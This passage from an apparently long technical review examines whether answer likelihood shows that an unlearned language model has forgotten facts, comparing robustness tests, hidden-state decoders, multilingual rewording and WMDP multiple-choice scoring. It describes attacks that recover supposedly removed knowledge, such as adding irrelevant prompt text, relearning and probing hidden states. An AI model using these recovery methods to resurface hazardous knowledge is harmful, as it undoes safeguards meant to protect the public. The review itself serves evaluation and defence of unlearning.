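Neither pool contains an unlearned model. None of the 60 models is like the Llama that Yoon and colleagues tested, which had lost the phrasing of an answer but could still complete Al-Kuwaiti's name. A faithfulness of 0.82 therefore measures how well the score detects whether a model was trained on the facts, which is easier than detecting what knowledge remains after an unlearning method has directly targeted the score.

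Dorna and colleagues ran their robustness tests on roughly 400 unlearned models, produced with eight methods. Nobody knows what these models retain, so the tests are indirect. The researchers take a model that scores as unlearned on the metric, change it, and check whether it still scores as unlearned.

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights with less precision. Here each weight is stored in 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between two levels, rounding can bring it to the same level as the original model's weight. Quantisation adds no information about the authors, so a rise in the score afterwards suggests that the unlearned model still contained the facts.

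Because relearning adds information, the researchers trained both each unlearned model and a retrained model on the whole forget set for one pass. The retrained model was seeing those facts for the first time. If the unlearned model's score rises much faster than the retrained model's, the unlearned model may have been recovering knowledge that the metric had missed.

Write $m$ for the score before the change, $m'$ for the score after it, and $\Delta$ for $m'-m$. The two robustness scores are

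$$Q=\min\!\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right),\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right).$$

The paper prints the fraction in $Q$ upside down, which would penalise falls, but its text and plots show that $Q$ is meant to penalise rises. The metric's robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

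If quantisation doubles a model's score from 0.10 to 0.20, $Q$ is 0.5. If the score halves instead, $Q$ is 1. A metric that never changed would also have a $Q$ of 1, which is why Dorna and colleagues require faithfulness as well. Because $Q$ depends only on the ratio of the two scores, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a $Q$ of 0.1, although both values are far below what a retrained model would score. Answer probability can become that small, which may partly explain its low result of 0.60.

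$R$ can make excessive forgetting look like hidden knowledge. Suppose a retrained model starts at 0.12, an unlearned model starts at 0.01, and relearning brings both to 0.50. The retrained model gains 0.38 and the unlearned model gains 0.49, so $R$ is 0.78. It is below 1 only because the unlearned model started lower.

The excellent relearning result for paraphrased probability, 0.98, may partly reflect a lack of sensitivity, because a score that responds weakly to the facts tends to rise by similar amounts in both models. This result alone puts paraphrased probability ahead of plain probability overall, 0.73 to 0.72, even though it is clearly worse at identifying which models learned the facts. Dorna and colleagues chose which of the two to use for ranking unlearning methods partly because of that 0.01 margin.

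The robustness scores of 0.60 for probability and 0.95 for extraction strength also come from different sets of models. The researchers left out models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their utility, which is sensible because nobody would deploy them. They also left out models that the metric under test did not class as unlearned, using the threshold that best separated the two pools. Each metric had its own threshold and therefore its own selection of models.

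### Why a second study found 0.92 instead of 0.60

Lee and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with 20 metrics and found a faithfulness of 0.816 for answer probability, almost the same as before. This is a useful check on the calculation but hardly independent evidence, since they used the same base model, benchmark and design of two 30-model pools. For quantisation, however, they found 0.924, whereas Dorna and colleagues had found 0.60.

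One difference is the formula. Lee and colleagues object that the original version overlooks falls. Quantisation can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows, and the original $Q$ counts this as perfect stability. They use symmetric versions instead:

$$Q_{\text{sym}}=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|},\qquad R_{\text{sym}}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}-\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}|+|\Delta_{\text{retrained}}|}.$$

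The new $Q$ is stricter about falls but more lenient about rises. When a score doubles, the old formula gives 0.50 and the new one 0.67. For any rise, the two are related by

$$Q_{\text{sym}}=\frac{2Q}{1+Q},$$

so a $Q$ of 0.60 becomes 0.75. An average over many models can't do better than that, because the curve bends downwards and any model whose score fell now loses points too. The change of formula can therefore raise an average of 0.60 to 0.75 at most.

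The rest of the difference has to come from the models. For the quantisation test, Dorna and colleagues used only models unlearned at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the lowest in their range, because quantisation is most likely to undo unlearning when the weights have moved little. Lee and colleagues list 150 unlearned models and mention no such restriction. Only a third of these used that rate, and the rest used rates 2 to 30 times as high. Low-rate models probably made up an even smaller share of those counted in the test, since they often forget too little to pass the metric's threshold. Both teams used 4-bit quantisation from the same software library, so the rounding itself is an unlikely cause.

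So the lower figure is closer to a worst case, and the higher one is an average over a range of settings. A developer who unlearned at a low learning rate to protect the model's other abilities should pay more attention to the 0.60 and score the model again after quantising it.

The relearning score for probability fell only from 0.70 to 0.642, but the truth ratio's fell from 0.43 to 0.234. The truth ratio dropped from a tie for third among 12 metrics to 16th among 20, although its faithfulness was still 0.947. Probability tied for fifth. These shifts suggest that overall rankings depend heavily on how researchers choose the models and define robustness.

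#### A likelihood read through another model

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison to test a metric of their own, the Unlearning Depth Score. It uses activation patching, which means copying a model's internal state at one layer into another model while both process the same text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Feed the question and reference answer to the original model and record the log-probability of the fact tokens.
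2. Copy in the retrained model's state at one layer, at the positions where the model is about to predict the fact, and measure how far the log-probability falls.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's state.
4. Divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average over the layers where step 2 had a noticeable effect, giving more weight to larger effects.

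A value of 0 means the original model could still recover the fact from the unlearned model's internal state, and 1 means it could recover no more than from the retrained model's. The metric had a faithfulness of 0.971 and scored 0.968 for quantisation and 0.900 for relearning, the best overall result in the study.

This is still a teacher-forced likelihood, but unlike the ordinary score, it covers only the fact tokens, uses a model with the facts to read them out, and takes a retrained model as the standard. That standard may give it an advantage, because the pool without the facts consists of similar models. But the standard isn't enough by itself, since two other internal measures that used it had faithfulness of only 0.648 and 0.712. The first compared the geometry of the models' internal states, and the second compared their sensitivity to weight changes.

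### An earlier test based on correlation

In 2024, Wang and colleagues had no models whose knowledge was known, so they correlated the scores of unlearned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B models before and after interference. They measured likelihood with perplexity, using a logarithmic scale because the raw values were too large to handle.

Perplexity was almost as robust as extraction strength to prompts designed to get around the unlearning and to random changes to some of the answer's tokens. Extraction strength was clearly more robust to relearning and to probing, which tries to read the answers out of the models' inner layers. On data the models were supposed to keep, perplexity before probing was negatively correlated with perplexity after it, so models that scored better before probing tended to score worse afterward.

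They argue that a fair test should change how a model behaves without changing what it knows. They consider prompting and probing closer to this ideal than relearning, which teaches the model the answers again. Perplexity therefore did well on one of the two tests they trust most and badly on the other. The probing result also has a weakness. They trained the decoders that read the inner layers on all of TOFU, including the forget set, so a decoder could have learned some answers itself.

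If three unlearned models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after an attack, the correlation between the two sets of scores is perfect even though all three models seem to have recovered the facts. A few collapsed models with enormous losses can also produce a strong correlation by themselves. Dorna and colleagues therefore compare each model's rise with a retrained model's, because some change after relearning is normal. They also tried probing but left it out of their ranking because almost every metric scored 1.

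### Models that also read images

In October 2026, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, extended the test to models that answer questions about pictures. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and a privacy benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, and compared 13 metrics. The results for probability and the truth ratio differ from those for text models:

| | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
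|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | | | |
| Faithfulness | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Quantisation | 0.60 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| Relearning | 0.70 | 0.642 | 0.789 |
| **Truth ratio** | | | |
| Faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Quantisation | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Relearning | 0.43 | 0.234 | 0.992 |

Here plain probability separated the pools better than the truth ratio or the loss-based membership attack, which had a faithfulness of 0.813. The advantage of relative scores on TOFU therefore does not hold generally. The two metrics with higher faithfulness than probability both compare distributions with those of a retrained model, and the better of them reached 0.991. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had the highest overall score, 0.950.

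BLEU's result may be partly due to how little the models had learned. When Chen and colleagues compared unlearning methods on the same benchmark, the model trained on everything correctly filled in 13.5 per cent of the blanks in the forget-set questions, and the retrained model 12.5 per cent. Their ROUGE scores were also close (0.242 and 0.207). But the average probability of the reference answer was 0.499 for the first model and 0.254 for the second, so the likelihood reflected training that hardly affected what the model wrote.

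If the models in the metric test had learned equally little, measures based on written answers had little room to rise after quantisation or relearning. These measures would then seem robust because there was little to recover, which could explain part of ROUGE's scores of 0.992 and 0.964 on those tests.

### From whole models to single facts

Both text studies ran the pool test only on a one-billion-parameter model. The facts came from a few hundred sentences about invented authors, and most of the models were trained on these sentences five or ten times in nearly the same form. A real fact learned in pretraining may appear in thousands of documents with different wording, and the reference answer may not match any of them. Paraphrased probability, with a faithfulness of 0.71, may better indicate how the score would perform on such facts. Dorna and colleagues accept that the existing benchmarks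 may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice.

The pools also compare models trained on all the forgotten authors with models trained on none of them. Unlearning more often produces a model between these extremes, and a metric that separates the extremes may fail to detect that a tenth of the facts remain. Lee and colleagues tested their own metric on models that had never seen 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the forget set, which scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. The metric's definition fixes the last value, but the other two show that the metric tracks partial knowledge. The order was the same at three and eight billion parameters. The same models could be used to test answer probability.

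A high AUC for whole models is weak evidence about any one question, because each model's score is an average over 400 answers. Suppose models trained on the facts average 0.42 and the others 0.40, and scores on individual questions vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the variation is independent from question to question, the standard deviation of a model's average score is only 0.01. The 0.02 difference between the groups then gives an AUC of 0.92 for whole models but 0.53 for a single question, which is barely better than guessing.

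Unlearning can also remove knowledge very unevenly within one model. Lee and colleagues examined a model trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. By their metric, it had erased 0.624 of the knowledge behind 21 yes-or-no answers, but less than 0.05 of the knowledge behind names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. The average over all 361 answers was 0.076, which describes neither group well.

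## Whether the likelihood of one answer can stand for knowing a fact

A paper that offers a low answer likelihood as proof of forgetting relies on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the model knew the fact, it would give this answer a high probability after this question.
2. The model gives this answer a low probability after this question.
3. Therefore, the model doesn't know the fact.

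The argument is valid, and one forward pass is enough to check its second premise. The first premise is an assumption about how models express what they know, and the argument is sound only if that assumption is true.

Some researchers make low answer likelihood a condition of training. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) trains a model to do well on the retain set while keeping its average loss on the forget set above a chosen threshold. Once the model consistently meets this condition, the pressure to forget fades and can switch off entirely. With the usual loss per token, a threshold of 2.1 corresponds to a geometric mean score of about 0.12. A model could reach that average by raising the loss on a tenth of the answers to 21 while still reciting the rest. Choi and colleagues caution that their training makes the forgetting stable under small changes to the weights, which doesn't by itself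 imply resistance to adversarial prompts or other attempts at recovery.

### When a model knows an answer it rarely gives

The first premise is reasonable for a TOFU model before unlearning, because the model learned each fact through one particular sentence. The premise no longer holds once gradient ascent or NPO has made that sentence unlikely without removing the fact.

The likelihood of one answer can fail to show whether a model knows a fact, even when the model has not undergone unlearning. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowing the answer to a question as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and measures it as the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the model ranks correctly. The ranking can use token likelihoods or a function that reads the model's internal states. The researchers generated 1,000 answers per question and used a language model to judge whether each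 was correct. In extreme cases, a model knew the answer perfectly by this definition but almost never produced it, even with repeated sampling.

These invented probabilities show how ranking and likelihood can disagree after unlearning:

| Model | Correct answer | Three wrong answers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 3 of 3 |
| Unlearned, still prefers the truth | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.001 | 3 of 3 |
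| Unlearned, prefers falsehoods | 0.02 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 of 3 |

Both unlearned models give the correct answer a likelihood of 0.02, but one ranks it first every time and the other never does. The likelihood of one answer therefore can't show whether a model still knows a fact. Ranking the correct answer first doesn't prove that it does either, because a model retrained without the fact may do the same when the answer is an obvious guess.

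### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers use a low score to support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that the model will not reproduce a particular text. A stronger claim is that it will not answer a particular question, and the strongest is that it no longer holds the information.

The case for the score is strong when the claim is about how likely a model is to reproduce a text. Sequence probability is exactly that likelihood, so the claim doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge. Calculating it can also establish rates far too low to confirm by sampling. However, the result covers only one exact string under one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

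The score is indirect evidence that the model won't answer the question. Li and colleagues call replies that only reword the forgotten answer "spurious unlearning", and one string's likelihood can't rule these out. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* proposes a method for choosing which languages to unlearn a fact in, designed to lower the likelihood that remains in other languages. Compared with three arbitrary choices, the method also reduced the share of written answers that leaked everything, from 29.4 to 25.6 per cent for one model family, 27.3 to 25.2 for another and 28.5 to 25.7 for a third. Lower likelihood went with less leakage, but about a quarter of the answers still leaked in full.

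The claim that the information is gone from the model goes furthest beyond what the score measures, but not every developer needs to make that claim. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress it in the output. It treats suppression as the more practical goal because complete and irreversible removal is hard to guarantee.

According to *The Erasure Illusion* (2025), removal can mean either producing a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the exact examples in the forget set, or erasing everything that someone could learn or derive from them. Under the broader meaning, the forget set is often only a partial sample of the knowledge to be removed, because similar information may appear elsewhere in the training data. A low likelihood for every answer in the set would then be only weak evidence that the model has lost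 that knowledge.

### The same question in other words and languages

If the score measured knowledge of a fact, it would not depend much on how a researcher asked for the fact. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* tests this with TOFU and other facts in 174 combinations of language and script. The researchers fine-tuned three families of small models in 27 languages, one language at a time, and produced a matching retrained model for each. They then made each fine-tuned model unlearn the facts in the same language and measured how much of the gap in average likelihood between the original and retrained models had closed. They stopped once at least 95 per cent of the gap had closed in the training language, so every model had forgotten by the ordinary score. The table gives the percentage of the gap that had closed, where values above 100 mean that the likelihood fell below the retrained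 model's.

| Method | Training language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Still open in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97 | 91 | 82 | 49 |
| Gradient difference | 100 | 96 | 111 | 26 |
| RMU | 100 | 91 | 64 | 75 |

Forgetting carried over well to other languages when only the question was translated, and less reliably when the answer was translated too. Results varied widely between languages. Gradient difference overshot the retrained model on average, but in 29 per cent of the other languages it closed less than 90 per cent of the gap. For RMU, the share was 82 per cent.

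These percentages can make a small leak look large. Fine-tuning had raised the likelihood of an answer by 0.82 on average in the training language but by only 0.09 when the question and answer were both in another language, and three quarters of an increase that small may be very little probability.

The written answers are more worrying. In a further experiment, the researchers taught models the facts in six languages and then made them unlearn the facts only in English. Afterwards, 55 per cent of answers across the six languages still revealed the whole fact. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14 per cent but raised the share of gibberish from 3 to 17 per cent. The models had studied a translation of every fact, which makes the survival of the other versions less surprising. Even so, a low score in English can be a poor guide to what a multilingual model still knows.

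A change of script can matter as much as a change of language. One fact the researchers unlearned was the main genre of the invented author Kalkidan Abera. They used a question in Hindi written with Latin letters and an answer in the usual Hindi script. The likelihood of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in the usual script, the likelihood fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The answer string was identical in both tests, so the choice of reference answer can't explain the difference. Across 318 facts, the answers lost considerably more likelihood when the test question was in the script used for unlearning.

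Rewording within English had smaller effects. After unlearning, the name of an author born in Baku had a likelihood of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is". The researchers ranked nine kinds of rewording, and changing the modal verb left the answer most accessible in all three model families. But questions reworded this way also had the highest likelihoods before unlearning. They scored higher than other kinds in 78 per cent of comparisons before unlearning and 68 per cent afterwards. The ranking therefore probably reflects how easy the questions were for the models as much as which ones the unlearning missed.

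*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found that changing the language can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning succeeded, mainly with one method and five languages. By contrast, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter and found that it remained less familiar with the books than the original model in Spanish and Russian too. The original model was weak in those languages, however, so the translated questions could reveal less.

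### Answers recovered from hidden states

At each layer, a model represents the text as lists of numbers called hidden states. A final matrix turns the last hidden state into a logit for every token. The likelihood score depends only on those logits, so it can't measure anything in the hidden states that has no effect on the logits.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, put this into mathematical form. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction adds almost the same amount to every logit. The softmax function cancels any equal shift, so the token probabilities barely change. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest deviation from an equal shift, $S$ the secret fact, $\mu_S$ the average position of the hidden state along this direction for a given fact, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. The information that the next token reveals about the fact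 is then at most

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a variance of 1, this is about 0.00014 bits. The researchers also derive a minimum for the information in the hidden state, and this minimum doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Training could therefore make the output almost uninformative without removing the fact from the hidden states.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that unlearning methods cause it. Its two bounds also aren't directly comparable, because the upper bound for the output is conditioned on the preceding text and the lower bound for the hidden state is not.

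Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for the effect in real models by training a separate decoder for each layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested on the rest. One question about a news article was when Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a third method gave 2004, 2000 and 2001, but the decoders attached to a late layer of each model gave the correct answer, 2005. On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more from the hidden states than from the output.

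The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers report no decoder results for a model that never saw the facts. A decoder trained on most of the forget set learns what the answers look like, and on TOFU it may also learn details about an author that help it answer the remaining questions about that author. Some of the recovered information could therefore come from the decoder. Three correct years from three unlearned models are unlikely to be luck, but the average leakage has no baseline. Lee and colleagues' activation patching is less prone to this error because it compares each unlearned model with a retrained one.

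In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) test for knowledge of a subject without training a decoder. They give a model a question about the subject and an anonymised version of it, then subtract one hidden state from the other. They expect the differences for many questions to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. Their best measures separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried.

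The comparison is flawed because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions cover at least five unrelated authors, so the scatter may partly reflect the variety of subjects. After unlearning, the measures were moderately correlated with how much knowledge the researchers could recover, but the direction of the correlation depended on the recovery method. The approach is therefore more promising as a complement to the likelihood score than as a replacement.

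### Facts the model can work out

A model that cannot recall a fact may still know enough to infer it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in Harry Potter. A model that forgets they are siblings can still work it out if it remembers that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The likelihood of the sentence about siblings does not measure whether the model remembers who their parents are.

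The test used 100 facts about the books that each of two large models knew and that had the most supporting paths. A supporting path is a chain of other known facts that together imply the fact being tested. Its strength is the model's confidence in its weakest fact. If the model is 90 per cent sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 80 per cent sure that he is Ginny's, the path has a strength of 0.8. If unlearning lowers the second figure to 60 per cent, the path loses a quarter of its strength and scores 0.25. A path scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The overall score is the average of these values, from 0 if the paths are intact to 1 if they are all broken.

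The table shows the results for two methods when they unlearned only the target facts, the targets and a small set of supporting facts chosen to break every path the search had found, or the targets and all the supporting facts in those paths.

| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and selected facts | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
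| Qwen3.5-27B, NPO with retain training | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B, gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, NPO with retain training | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Unlearning only the targets with NPO on Gemma left most of the support in place. The perfect score for gradient ascent on the same model is misleading, because the model's accuracy on a reasoning test and its agreement with the original model on neighbouring facts both fell to zero. The 0.80 for gradient ascent on Qwen is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers asked the model to forget only the targets and the broken paths represent damage to other facts.

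An intact path shows that a model has what it needs to infer the fact, but the model may still not infer it. *GONE* (2026) comes closer to testing whether it does. It prompts the unlearned model for the fact through paraphrases, reversed relations and chains of reasoning, and measures how much of the answer appears in the replies.

Whether a surviving inference counts as a failure depends on the goal of unlearning. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the sentence about siblings, the inference is not a failure, because the retrained model could still make it from the sentences about the parents. If the goal is to keep dangerous knowledge from users, it makes little difference whether the model recalls the answer or derives it.

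### When the scored answer is a single letter

Tests of dangerous knowledge often score a single token rather than a whole sentence. The best-known benchmark, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the reference answer is usually the letter of the correct option. The likelihood of that letter needs no correction for length, but it depends heavily on whether the model answers in the expected format.

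Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the correct letter a probability of 0.02, each of the other three letters 0.01, and other ways of starting a reply the remaining 0.95. The likelihood score is only 0.02, although the correct letter is twice as probable as any other letter. A model that always replies with a letter but has no information about the answer would give each letter 0.25 and score more than ten times as high. Benchmarks therefore usually report accuracy, by checking which of the four letters has the highest logit.

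Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared accuracy based on the logits with accuracy based on the token the model would actually write. If unlearned models knew the answers but refused to write a letter, the logit-based accuracy should have been higher. The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU or ELM, accuracy on reworded questions was about 30 per cent by either measure, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

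The two models reached 30 per cent accuracy in different ways. The ELM model wrote a letter about 90 per cent of the time and was right in about 30 per cent of cases. The RMU model wrote a letter only 40 per cent of the time, but about 40 per cent of those letters were correct. When it did not write a letter, its letter logits predicted the correct answer no better than chance. Jang and colleagues conclude that the format of the models' answers was not masking knowledge.

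Jang and colleagues scored replies without an answer letter at 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing. If they had counted these replies as wrong, the RMU model would have scored about 16 per cent, and its failure to follow the format would have looked like extra forgetting.

The two measures can agree even when the model still has the knowledge, because both use its prediction at the same position after the same prompt. When the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt, the ELM model's accuracy rose to 57.3 per cent, most of the way back to the original model's, and its logit-based accuracy rose too. The added text contained nothing about biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The same change had little effect on models trained with RMU and the other methods.

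Even RMU's resistance may be partly specific to multiple choice. Reisizadeh and colleagues turned the WMDP biology questions into open ones and had a language model grade the answers. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods they compared, 31.2 per cent against 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO, but their decoders recovered substantially more from its hidden states than from theirs. They point out that unlearning can ruin a multiple-choice score by changing the ranking of a few tokens at one position. These decoder results also lack an untrained baseline, so the reversal is clearer evidence that the test format matters than of how much knowledge RMU left behind.

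In a multiple-choice test, the likelihood of the correct letter is weaker evidence of knowledge than the likelihood of a full sentence, because the letter doesn't state the fact. "C" is correct only because of the order of the options, and a different order could make "A" correct for the same fact. To choose the correct letter, a model has to recognise the right option and connect it to its label. Unlearning can break that connection and leave the model able to state the answer in words.

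Explaining or applying knowledge requires much more than recognising it. To help someone with a laboratory procedure, a model would have to recall the steps without seeing them listed, put them in order, and notice when something had gone wrong. The likelihood of a single answer letter measures none of these abilities, and a model can pick correct options by elimination without being able to give useful help. A rise or fall in that likelihood is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the model is.

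### What a mixed set of tests adds

Defenders of the likelihood score can reply that no finite set of tests proves the absence of knowledge, because there is always another question, language or recovery method to try. Peleg and colleagues agree that researchers can observe only what a model outputs, not what it knows, and that there is "no true oracle" for its knowledge. Defenders can then argue that if no test provides proof, it is sensible to choose one that is easy to run and repeat.

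Some tests provide more reassurance than others, even if none can prove that a model has forgotten a fact. Suppose there is an even chance that a model still knows a fact, and a test detects remaining knowledge half the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model still knows the fact falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If three such tests miss cases independently and all find nothing, the chance falls to 11 per cent. If all three miss the same cases, as likelihood, loss and perplexity on one string would, it stays at 33 per cent.

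The Harry Potter model that Lynch and colleagues examined shows the benefit of using different kinds of test. Its developers had GPT-4 grade its completions of Harry Potter passages for familiarity with the books, and it scored 77 per cent lower than the original model. But it did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions. Simple classifiers trained on its hidden states also identified the answers to easy questions as accurately as classifiers trained on the original's. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score favoured the unlearning method, which had trained the model to avoid terms specific to the books. Answer likelihood favours gradient ascent in the same way, because gradient ascent trains the model to make the answer less likely.

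Adding tests can also introduce errors. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that some tests give the model substantial new information and may teach it the answers again. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible and take the task into account, because results vary considerably between tasks. Relearning tests and trained decoders are the most likely to add information, so they most need a retrained model for comparison.

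A mixed set also has to include a check that the model still works. Jang and colleagues found that models unlearned with several methods resisted every change of prompt but had also lost general ability, which may explain part of their resistance. Yüce and colleagues report separate measures of forgetting, how well it holds up when the prompt changes, and remaining ability, because no single score covers all three.

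The right mix of tests depends on the claim and on who will have access to the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers claim only what they have demonstrated, and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* calls for benchmarks to list which routes to the information they tested. People who use a model through a chat service can reword or translate a question, but they can't read its hidden states or train it further. Anyone who downloads the weights can do both. A developer who plans to release the weights therefore needs tests of hidden states and relearning, even if the model never gives the answer in conversation.
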